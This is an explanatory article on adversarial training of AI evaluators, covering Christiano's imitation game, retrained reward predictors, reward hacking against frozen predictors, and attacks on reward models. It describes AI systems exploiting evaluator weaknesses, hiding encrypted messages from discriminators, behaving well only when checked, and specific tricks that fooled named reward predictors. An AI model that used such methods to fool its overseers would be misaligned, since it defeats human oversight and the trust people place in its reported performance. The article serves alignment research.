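Christiano derives his exact definition of what the intersection can achieve by asking what must be true if training fails. Suppose Arthur never learns to achieve a task $X$. Hugh always achieves it, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Her classifier also sorts the successful ways of doing $X$ into a set $H$ that she attributes to Hugh and a set $A$ that she attributes to Arthur. If the game is stuck, Arthur can't learn to do $X$ by any method in $H$, and Hugh can't learn to do it by any method in $A$. The intersection can achieve $X$ if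 Eva cannot learn any division with these two properties.

This makes the result depend on Eva as well as on the other two. A more discerning Eva can find a division that a weaker one would miss, which shrinks the intersection. For example, she might notice that the robot's gripper leaves slightly different marks on the blocks, and Hugh would then have to copy those marks even though nobody cares about them.

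Running this game for every decision would take far too much human time, so Arthur would normally act without it. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process would pause before Arthur's action took effect. Hugh would study the situation without seeing what Arthur had chosen, ask Eva how she would judge, and produce his own action. Eva would then guess which action was whose. Arthur chooses every action to maximize the expected payoff, assuming this check will happen, so a few checks can influence many actions.

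*Mimicry and meeting halfway* argues that this is safer than ordinary reinforcement learning because nothing in the game optimises for results in the world. Arthur tries only to win a guessing game, and all the effort to achieve $X$ comes from Hugh. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she can take it as a sign that Arthur chose the action, and Arthur does best to avoid one. This second argument depends on how well Eva can foresee an action's consequences.

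The drawback is that Arthur can't learn to do anything that Hugh can't. Christiano hopes to overcome this by giving Hugh better and better AI assistants, trained by the same method, so that the "human" in the game is Hugh working with his assistants. He said he was less sure of this step than of the similar step for agents trained on human approval. He also thought imitating a person is often harder than achieving the same goal directly, because an imitator has to reproduce habits and quirks that don't affect the task. An agent trained on approval can ignore them.

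### An evaluator that looks for its own mistakes

The other version of the game keeps the goal of maximising approval and tries to correct the evaluator's errors as they appear. Amodei and colleagues proposed it in June 2016. They remarked that an ordinary reward function is a static object, and suggested that it should be an agent too. It could explore to find situations that the system in training rates highly and a human would rate low. They compared this with GANs and listed it among several preliminary ideas, but reported no experiment.

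A third answer, C, shows how the correction might work. People never give this answer. It could be a confident paragraph with an invented citation. The evaluator is now a reward predictor, and it is wrong about C:

| Answer | How often people give it | True approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | never | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A frozen predictor would leave the agent answering C for good. If people keep judging the agent's answers, training instead goes through a loop.

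1. The agent discovers C and shifts towards it. Predicted approval rises from 0.90 to 0.95, while true approval falls from 0.90 to 0.10.
2. People judge a sample of the agent's recent answers. Ten of them are C, and people approve of one.
3. The predictor retrains on these judgements. Suppose that it works like a simple tally and that its original estimate carried the weight of 100 judgements, 95 of them favourable. Its new estimate for C is 96/110, or about 0.87.
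4. The agent trains on the new scores and goes back to A.

Ten judgements were enough because the predictor only had to rank C below A, but it still overrates C by a wide margin. On a harder question, where the best honest answer has a predicted approval of 0.80, a trick with a score of 0.87 would win again and people would have to judge more examples of it. So the loop corrects an error only enough to stop the agent from using it. A real predictor is a network, so it may generalise from ten bad citations to all invented citations, or it may learn only that these ten were bad. If the predictor overrates a thousand tricks and has to learn about each one separately, at ten judgements each, the loop needs 10,000 judgements and a thousand periods of bad behaviour.

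The loop also corrects only the answers people see. If the agent answers C once in 10,000 times, a random sample needs about 100,000 answers to include ten examples. That may not matter for an invented citation, but it would matter a great deal for a rare and disastrous action. This is a good reason to have the evaluator search for such answers, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, instead of waiting for the agent to produce them. A search for the highest-scoring answer would find C immediately, and a person could reject it before the agent used it.

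A KL penalty can also limit how often the agent gives C while the predictor is wrong. If the reference model gives C with a probability of 1 in 10,000, C makes up about 0.02% of the agent's answers with $\beta = 0.1$ and 73% with $\beta = 0.005$. The stronger penalty gives people time to find the error, but it also keeps the agent from moving all the way to A.

The discriminator in the matching game would handle C more easily. People never give C, so $D^*$ is 0 for it whenever the agent gives it, however good it looks. An imitation game needs no human judgements to label answers, because the training program already knows which ones came from the agent, whereas every label in an approval game requires one. But the discriminator would reject a brilliant new answer just as firmly as an invented citation.

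Amodei and colleagues also suggest the opposite approach, training the reward function beforehand and then holding it fixed, for cases where the agent can influence its own reward. An agent whose answers become training data for its evaluator has some such influence, and if people supply the judgements, it may also gain by misleading or pressuring them. Holding the reward fixed removes this influence but also prevents later corrections to the reward. Since a fixed predictor never corrects C, retraining looks like the better choice as long as people can recognise bad answers.

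The loop works only if that last condition holds. Suppose C is so polished that people approve of it at a rate of 0.95 and would reject it only after an hour of checking. The predictor's score then correctly predicts what people will say, and more judgements of the same kind will not lower it.

### How strong the evaluator has to be

Amodei and colleagues noted, without elaborating, that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense". *Mimicry and meeting halfway* mentions that GANs work best when the two networks are roughly equal in strength. These requirements are in tension, and it isn't obvious that either kind of strength can be measured on a single scale.

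The evaluator doesn't always need to be able to do the task. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, another Arbital page, gives the example of Sudoku. People always produce valid solutions, and checking a filled-in grid is far easier than filling it in, so a simple program can expose an imitator that is otherwise much more capable than the program.

For other tasks the agent has the advantage, and a system with greater general ability can still lose. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary specifically to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of it. KataGo was the stronger system by any ordinary standard, and Go should have been a favourable case for it, since the point of the game is to withstand an opponent.

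An evaluator might well have weaknesses like KataGo's, and an agent in training is well placed to find them. The agent is more likely to exploit them if it has more to gain and can search more effectively. Reinforcement learning against a reward predictor gives it both a large potential gain and an effective way to search. Ordinary supervised imitation carries less of this risk, because the agent only fits recorded examples and there is no evaluator to fool. This matters for Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns supervised imitation. An agent that learns by fooling a discriminator is also trying to imitate, but it is again rewarded for exploiting another network's mistakes.

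Continued human feedback helps only if people correct the evaluator faster than the agent finds new weaknesses in it. People work at a roughly constant speed, while agents are getting faster and more capable. Alignment researchers have therefore suggested giving the evaluator extra training that the agent doesn't get. Some of these ideas come from AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against a league of opponents, including earlier versions of itself.

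One idea is to train the evaluator on the agent's old behaviour as well as its latest, so that old ways of fooling it don't start to work again. Abbeel and Ng already trained their classifier this way. In his Arbital essay, Christiano mentions a version with strong guarantees for two-player games, in which each player trains against all past strategies with equal weight and gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The evaluator's training could also simulate the agent's next few updates and choose changes to the evaluator that the agent can't easily get around. Metz and colleagues used this method, called unrolling, for GANs with the roles swapped. The evaluator can also train on examples with small changes designed to mislead it.

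The boldest suggestion is to search for the input the evaluator scores highest and train the evaluator on it as an example of bad behaviour. In the table above, this would work at first, because the highest-scoring answer is C. After one or two corrections, though, A scores highest, and the same procedure would teach the evaluator that A is bad. A person needs to look at the result before labelling it. With that check, the procedure is the search that Amodei and colleagues described.

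A discriminator can also get too far ahead of the agent and become too accurate to guide it. This is less of a problem for a reward predictor, which can score one bad answer 0.2 and another 0.3, so the agent can learn from the difference. The evaluator should presumably be hard to exploit but still score some bad answers higher than others.

How bad it is for the evaluator to fall behind depends on the agent. In GAN training, the generator and discriminator can overtake each other many times, and the bad images produced along the way do no harm. An evaluator for chatbot answers can probably also fall behind for a while and catch up. But some alignment researchers worry about an agent capable enough to make its advantage permanent, for example by behaving well whenever it expects a check. For such an agent, the evaluator would need to stay ahead throughout training. The GAN game doesn't guarantee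 this, because its convergence proof covers only where training ends up and allows any amount of bad output before then.

### Differences that the evaluator can't see

Training does not remove a difference between the imitator's output and human output if the discriminator never detects it. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who produce photos of cat drawings. The imitator produces similar photos but hides messages in them, a practice called steganography. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, the imitator still gets a perfect score.

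Hiding a message like this is easy. In a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the last binary digit of each colour value is mostly noise, and an imitator could replace it without any visible change. This leaves room for about 24,000 characters of text. If the imitator encrypts the text first, it looks like noise. A discriminator without the key would have to break the encryption to detect the message, so training a bigger discriminator wouldn't help much.

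The adversarial game doesn't reward hidden messages, so an imitator would need some other reason to write them. The example shows a gap in what the game can guarantee, but it isn't evidence that imitators tend to hide messages. This gap matters most if one expects the agent to have aims of its own. The game can also miss ordinary faults, such as a subtle security hole in a program that otherwise looks like a human programmer's work.

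The Arbital page describes an alternative without this problem, which it calls retrodiction. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer instead of producing one for a discriminator to judge. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer a human actually gave. Any probability it assigns to photos with hidden messages leaves less for the photos that people really take, which lowers its expected score. Language models learn to predict human text with essentially this score.

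Retrodiction has two weaknesses that a discriminator avoids. First, some behaviour is easy to produce but hard to assign a probability to. An imitator, like a person, can multiply two large primes and write down the result, but to give that result the right probability, it would have to recognise the number as a product of two large primes, which may require factoring it. Second, it is hard to tell from the score alone how good the imitator is in absolute terms. A poor score on Sudoku could mean that the imitator can't solve the puzzles or that people's answers are hard to predict, whereas a discriminator would check the grid.

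Hidden differences cause a different problem for reward predictors. A predictor doesn't score answers on whether they look human, so the agent doesn't have to hide anything that people fail to penalise. If people would disapprove of a security hole but never notice it, the predictor learns to predict approval for programs that contain one.

### Many evaluators fit the same examples

Even if the agent ends up with no way to fool the evaluator, the evaluator may not have learned what people want. It has learned a rule that accepts all the good examples and rejects everything bad that the agent has tried. Many rules do that, just as many reward functions can explain the same expert's behavior.

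A predictor trained on a person's labels could learn the rule "the answer is true" or the rule "the answer would convince the person checking it". The two rules agree on every example the person judged correctly, but the second fits the labels better where the person made a mistake. More training could therefore make the problem worse, because a better predictor also learns to predict people's mistakes.

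Supporters of the adversarial game can reply that it produces an endless supply of new bad examples close to the evaluator's current boundary. These are much more informative than a fixed dataset, and each one that people label correctly rules out some wrong rules. GANs give some support to this argument. Nobody can write down what makes an image look like a photograph, yet a discriminator given only real images and the generator's latest attempts can train the generator to come very close. But even good generated images often contain small artefacts, so adversarial training doesn't remove every error.

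When a discriminator learns to recognise a dataset of photographs, it has learned the right thing, because every example really is a photograph. A dataset of preferences consists of people's judgements, and people can be wrong about what they would want if they knew more. New bad examples from the agent don't correct those errors, but new information from people might, particularly where two plausible rules disagree and people have the time and tools to check.

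The game seems weakest in this respect when the evaluator never consults people after the start and learns only from a fixed set of good examples and the agent's growing list of failures. The evaluator then treats everything the agent does as bad until the agent's behaviour looks like the good examples. The agent therefore learns to match those examples, and its results can't be much better than they are.

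### Would the highest-scoring face look like a face?

Faces also came up in a dispute over how well a learned evaluator would capture human values. Some alignment researchers had argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a description that leaves out one part of them could lead to a terrible result. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face looks wrong without a nose, yet networks that learn to generate faces from examples don't leave it out. By analogy, networks that learn values from examples may not leave out anything important either.

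Critics replied that an agent would search for whatever scores highest, rather than generate typical examples. They thought the right comparison was the image that a face detector scores highest, and they expected that image to look nothing like a person. Some evidence for this came from DeepDream, a technique that changes an image to increase a network's response to, say, dogs, and produces grotesque pictures covered in dog parts.

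Defenders of the analogy pointed out that image generators such as diffusion models draw samples rather than maximise a face score. One defender took StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN trained on faces, set its input noise to zero, the single most probable value, and got an ordinary face. The critics were talking about the discriminator, though, and the most probable noise doesn't have to produce the image that the discriminator would score highest.

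The two sides were largely discussing different things, one matching people's behaviour and the other maximising a score. Grace's analogy gives good reason to think that a network can learn to produce behaviour like people's without leaving out anything obvious. It gives much less reason to think that a network's scores will stay accurate when an agent searches for the highest one. In the example with answers A, B and C, an agent that matches people needs to know only that they say A and B, while an agent that maximises needs correct scores for every answer it might come across, including those nobody has ever given.

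One critic suggested testing this directly by freezing a GAN's discriminator, continuing to train the generator against it, and seeing whether the faces turn strange. The critic expected that they would but hadn't tried it. Theory supports at least the direction of this prediction. A generator trained against a frozen discriminator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator scores highest, and nothing in the discriminator's training ensures that this image is a face. In normal training, the discriminator would learn to reject that image once the generator started producing it.

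Discriminators can guide a generator to realistic faces even though they are easy to fool at any given moment, because each one only has to be right about what the generator is producing at the time. A defender of adversarial training can therefore argue that an evaluator of human preferences doesn't have to withstand every possible attack either, as long as it is accurate about what the agent does now and learns quickly when that changes. But this protection ends when the retraining does, which gives some support to the other side. An agent that keeps learning after people stop supplying labels is in the same position as a generator training against a frozen discriminator.

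## Retraining a reward predictor on human judgements while the agent learns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour while it trained, and kept retraining a reward predictor on those comparisons. The reward function therefore responded to the agent, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that it should. The agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without receiving the true score.

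### The training loop

Three processes run side by side.

1. The agent acts, and a policy-gradient method adjusts its policy to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that nobody could judge.
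3. The reward predictor trains on the comparisons collected so far, which changes the rewards that the agent receives.

People judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The predictor therefore gives each step $t$ its own reward $\hat r_t$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the totals:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t \in \text{clip 1}} \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in \text{clip 2}} \hat r_t\right)$$

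Christiano and colleagues adjusted this model to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Suppose the predictor scores one clip 6 points above the other and the person picks the lower one by accident. The ordinary loss is 6.0, so this one mistake can change the predictor a lot. With the adjustment, the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5%, and the loss from the same mistake is about 3.0.

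A changing reward also affects the choice of learning method. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods because these had already worked with changing rewards in adversarial imitation learning. For the robots, they adjusted the bonus for random actions, since an agent that has stopped exploring may not find the behaviour that scores well under a new reward. In the Atari games, they trained the predictor only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence. However, a predictor that drops its oldest comparisons could start to overrate old mistakes again.

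### How the loop differs from a GAN

A GAN's discriminator lowers its loss by giving generated samples low scores, whereas the reward predictor lowers its loss by correctly predicting which clip people will choose. Both clips in a pair come from the agent, so any preference favours something the agent did. If the agent learns to do something well, the predictor should score it highly, which improves both networks' results on their own objectives, so the game is not zero-sum. The two networks conflict only where the predictor is wrong, because the agent gains from being overrated until people's comparisons correct the error.

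The other difference is that people have to supply the labels, which limits how many the predictor gets. In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons while the agent took 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 of those steps, or about half a percent. A comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

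### What people's comparisons could teach

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained from 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the people with a program that always chooses the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This may be because the predictor also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes the task easier to learn.

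Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked as well as synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On Q*bert, agents trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

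The method is most useful for tasks that have no score. With 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright each time, without anyone having to demonstrate a backflip or define one mathematically.

### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the labels matters by collecting all of them at the beginning of training in one set of runs. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The labels were synthetic and therefore correct, but they covered only what the agent did early on. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the predictor presumably learned much more about losing points than about winning them.

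Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a harder test in which agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward predictor, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over 50 million steps. This beat imitation alone in 7 of 9 games. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the predictor from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

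The frozen predictor did not teach significantly better in any game than a predictor that was still learning, even though the frozen one had learned from every comparison made during a complete and successful run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse, because the new agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward dramatically while its true score collapsed.

This result fits the behaviour of GANs, where each discriminator only has to distinguish real data from the current generator's samples. Training with the first agent had corrected the errors that agent ran into, but the new agent found others. A predictor that is good at the end of one run therefore may not be safe to reuse for the next. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen predictors. With retraining, the true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially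 when labels were noisy, but the drops were temporary.

Some loopholes probably arose because a comparison shows which of two 25-step clips is better, but not which step earned the points. The predicted rewards matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues note that agents can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. For example, a predictor might assign part of the reward for collecting a key to the moment just before the agent reaches it. The agent could then earn more by hovering there than by taking the key. Comparisons also reveal little about the size of rewards, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it does to one worth 100.

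The loop was also slow to react, and it became slower as training went on because Ibarz and colleagues reduced the labelling rate. Their schedule works out at roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps near the start and 5 near the end. They picked clips at random, so at the final rate people saw about 10 clips in every 100,000 steps. A trick that filled half of the agent's play would show up at once, but one that appeared in one clip in a thousand would take about 10 million steps, a fifth of the whole run. With human labellers, new labels arrived only about every six hours, and the agent took another 1.2 million steps in that time.

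### How much could repeated retraining gain?

Gao and colleagues offer a way to estimate the benefit of retraining from their measurements of frozen predictors. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the score from the large predictor that stood in for human judgement followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the small predictor's errors eat into it. Using a larger predictor reduced $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged.

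The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the score peaks at 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55 nats and falls to 0.44 at 225 nats. At about 400 nats, the policy is no better than when it started.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward predictor, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

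Now suppose that people label new answers and the developers retrain the predictor $k$ times, at equal intervals along the way. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. With the same illustrative values and $d = 10$, a single round gives a score of 0.70. Four rounds with $d = 2.5$ each give 0.52 per round, or 2.08 in total.

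This estimate is optimistic. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it with repeated retraining, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. In the formula, the gain grows without limit as $k$ increases, because the original curve is infinitely steep at $d = 0$. The assumption of constant coefficients is also optimistic, since it implies that the agent gains as much in the fourth round as in the first, although the easy improvements would presumably come early. The formula also doesn't give the number of labels each round needs. Aouad and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons.

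The formula does suggest which errors retraining can fix. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike those in the predictor's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the predictor may learn that longer is better without limit, and the agent will end up writing answers longer than any that people have judged. New comparisons that include these answers can correct the predictor. Random noise in the predictor's scores also lowers $\alpha$, and retraining doesn't reverse that loss.

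### When the human label is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their experiment, in which the large predictor was correct by definition. They cite a real example that OpenAI published about the 2017 work. A simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball, because a hand in front of a ball can look like it is holding it on a flat screen.

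People would have made the same mistake in further comparisons from the same camera, but a view from a second camera might have helped. Contractors in the 2017 experiments were also told to base their decisions only on events they could see in the clip. This makes judgements quick and consistent, but it means the agent earns reward for how things look.

People can also mislead an agent by trying to help it. When Ibarz and colleagues ran their loop with contractors' labels and with synthetic ones, the contractors' labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beamrider. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the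 ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The same habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro, so it isn't obvious in advance whether this kind of guidance will help or harm.

Careless mistakes did less damage. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at those rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Most clips in that game contain no points, so the predictor has few informative comparisons and each mistake matters more. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, unlike a mistake that everyone makes, as with the robotic hand.

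### Asking people about behaviour that hasn't happened

To make better use of scarce labels, Christiano and colleagues tried showing people the pairs on which an ensemble of three predictors disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. People could also judge a behaviour only after the agent had produced it, which is a serious drawback if the behaviour is dangerous.

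Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removed this restriction with a method called ReQueST. The program first explores at random and learns a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then composes imaginary behaviour $\tau$ by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is how plausible the behaviour is according to the environment model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each round uses four versions of $J$. One looks for the highest predicted reward, which is where an agent would go to exploit the predictor. The others look for the lowest predicted reward, for disagreement among several predictors, and for behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the predictors retrain.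 The agent trains on the result only after this process has finished.

A small navigation task, in which the agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap, illustrates the search. A few demonstrations ran up and to the right from the starting corner into the goal, and the predictor wrongly extrapolated that the reward kept rising further in that direction. The first queries seeking the highest predicted reward were therefore in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user marked that corner as neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

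Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in that far corner, near the trap. With ReQueST, the predictor detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. When the labels came only from real behaviour in the training environment, the predictor detected no unsafe states and the agent fell into the trap 75% of the time.

The test favoured ReQueST because an ordinary agent had almost no chance of meeting the trap during training. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents from the usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the ordinary methods and sometimes worse. It is also unclear how much the search for overrated behaviour contributed. In the navigation task, leaving out the queries from that search did no harm, but leaving out the queries based on disagreement did. In a car-racing game, the queries for the lowest reward mattered most because they gave examples of driving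 off the road. The benefit seems to have come mainly from covering a wide range of behaviour.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, so they could label even queries that a real person would not understand. In the racing game, queries that ignored what the car could physically do were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when every imagined drive obeyed the environment model. But an accurate model is difficult to learn in a complicated world.

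### Training a second policy to find bad answers

Language models don't need an environment model for this purpose, because an answer is just text and a reward predictor can score it immediately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for overrated answers by training a second language model to write them. They call the method Adv-RM. The difficulty is recognising a bad answer without asking a person each time, and they used a second reward predictor for that. If $R_1$ is the score from the predictor under attack and $R_2$ the score from the other one, the attacking policy receives

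$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ \text{a much lower reward} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so the policy mostly looks for answers that the second predictor considers terrible, as long as the first considers them better than average. Both parts of this reward are important. In a test with a large predictor as the judge, 93% of attacks succeeded. Giving the two scores equal weight cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

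The method found obvious faults in three of the strongest public reward predictors of the time. Four people judged the attacks, comparing 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if people preferred the answer that the predictor scored lower. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy in the ordinary way on each predictor's score, but for much too long.

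| Reward predictor | Successful attacks, ordinary over-training | Successful attacks, Adv-RM | Answers it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | contain gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | have no punctuation |

A larger predictor with 340 billion parameters was still easy to fool. Tricks that worked on one predictor mostly failed on the others, which helps to explain why a second predictor can catch them. Another language model is not always a reliable judge of these attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter predictor, Llama 405B judged the attack successful in only 24% of cases, while people judged it successful in 83%.

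To repair a predictor, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attack marked as rejected. They then trained a new predictor from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. No person labelled the new pairs, so the method avoids the bottleneck of the 2017 loop.

The repaired predictor stayed frozen while an ordinary policy trained on it. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional predictor. In the test with the large predictor, its best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is more time before the policy starts to exploit the reward. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resembled each other and the predictor overfitted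 to them.

The second predictor is a limited substitute for a person. Disagreement between two predictors was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05) but strongly related on the attacks (−0.70), so only large disagreements are informative. More seriously, the search can't find an answer that both predictors overrate. Two predictors that learned from the same mistaken human labels would both score the hand that seems to hold the ball highly. Removing such shared errors requires better human judgements, because Adv-RM can only remove errors that are peculiar to one predictor.

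### Alternating the two updates

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) comes closer to a GAN, because the predictor and the language model take turns. In each round, the predictor first trains while the language model stays fixed, and then they swap. The predictor's loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(\text{GPT-4's answer} \succ \text{the model's answer}) + \beta_2\, L_{\text{BT}}(\text{human-preferred} \succ \text{human-rejected})$$

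Here $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the answer that should score higher on the left. The first part is a discriminator's task. It needs no new human labels because the program treats every answer from GPT-4 as better than the model's own answer to the same question. The second part uses a fixed set of human comparisons to keep the predictor close to what people prefer.

The experiments used language models with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. A predictor trained only on human comparisons agreed with people on 63.0% of test pairs. Agreement rose to 66.7% after one adversarial round and 67.6% after three, although the predictor's probabilities became somewhat less reliable. Examples of the model's current answers therefore helped the predictor predict human preferences in general.

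The language models improved too. One training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without using policy gradients. The DPO model beat the model it started from in 69% of comparisons when the conventional predictor chose the preferred answers, and in 74% when the adversarial predictor chose them. For the weakest method, which trains on the highest-scoring of several answers, the win rate hardly changed (35.8% to 36.4%).

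It is hard to say how much of this came from adversarial training, because the adversarial predictor also learned from GPT-4's answers and the conventional one did not. Training the language model directly on those answers raised its average score, as measured by a separate predictor, from 1.27 to 2.31. DPO alone reached 2.45 and DPO with the adversarial predictor reached 2.63, so adversarial training did help there. But with RRHF, a ranking loss, the adversarial version reached only 2.30, no better than training directly on GPT-4's answers. The DPO result also comes from a single round of training the predictor and the model, which is very short by the standards of a GAN, and only the weakest method ran for three rounds.

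Training a new predictor in each round was safer than continuing to train the same one, as a GAN does. The predictor kept across rounds produced the best language model in the second round, but its probabilities became much less reliable and it failed to train the model in the third round.

The human comparisons were also essential. Without the second part of the loss, the predictor becomes a plain discriminator, and its agreement with people fell to 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper judged it too poor to train a language model. That verdict is a little harsh, because the test measured how well the predictor picked the answer people preferred, and this one had only learned to tell GPT-4's answers from a weaker model's. It could do badly on that test and still give the weaker model a useful reward for writing more like GPT-4.

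## Language models rewarded by a discriminator

Other groups have trained language models from demonstrations alone, with a plain discriminator as the reward. Good answers are often easy to collect even when there are no human comparisons or automatic checks, as with poems, grant proposals or the replies of a better chatbot.

Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrated answers more probable. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, so mistakes can compound in the same way, whereas a model trained against a discriminator learns from the answers it writes itself.

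### Two early attempts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, replaced the reward predictor in RLHF with a discriminator trained alongside the language model, a method they called RLGAF. A small GPT-2 model trained this way to answer questions learned to keep its answers short, like the demonstrations, but not which words to use. They also tested the method on two models of 1.4 billion parameters. They rated answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad, adding a point for each step up from the original model's answer and subtracting one for each step down. RLGAF's best totals were +4 and +5, against −2 and +1 for RLHF, but a difference of a few points over 30 prompts is weak evidence that RLGAF works better.

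In the question-answering task, the discriminator learned much faster than the generator, which stopped improving once the discriminator rejected almost all of the generator's answers. Passing the discriminator's gradient back through softened word choices, as an image GAN does with pixels, also failed, because the generator collapsed into repeating one token or ending its answer immediately.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, pointed out a different problem. If GPT-4 wrote all the good examples and a small model wrote all the bad ones, a discriminator can separate them by frequently used verbs or formatting, and so learn which model wrote an answer instead of how good the answer is. They therefore fine-tuned the small model on the good examples first, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Both sets come from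 nearly the same network, so they differ mainly in what the fine-tuning changed.

They froze this discriminator and used it to pick the best of many answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the picks beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers in 68% of comparisons for harmlessness and 93% for helpfulness. Picking with a reward predictor trained on preference data worked about as well. They didn't try the full adversarial loop because they lacked the computing power.

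### Generative adversarial distillation

Retraining the discriminator is another way around the authorship problem. Once the student has copied the teacher's formatting, the discriminator can no longer use formatting to tell their outputs apart and has to learn some other difference.

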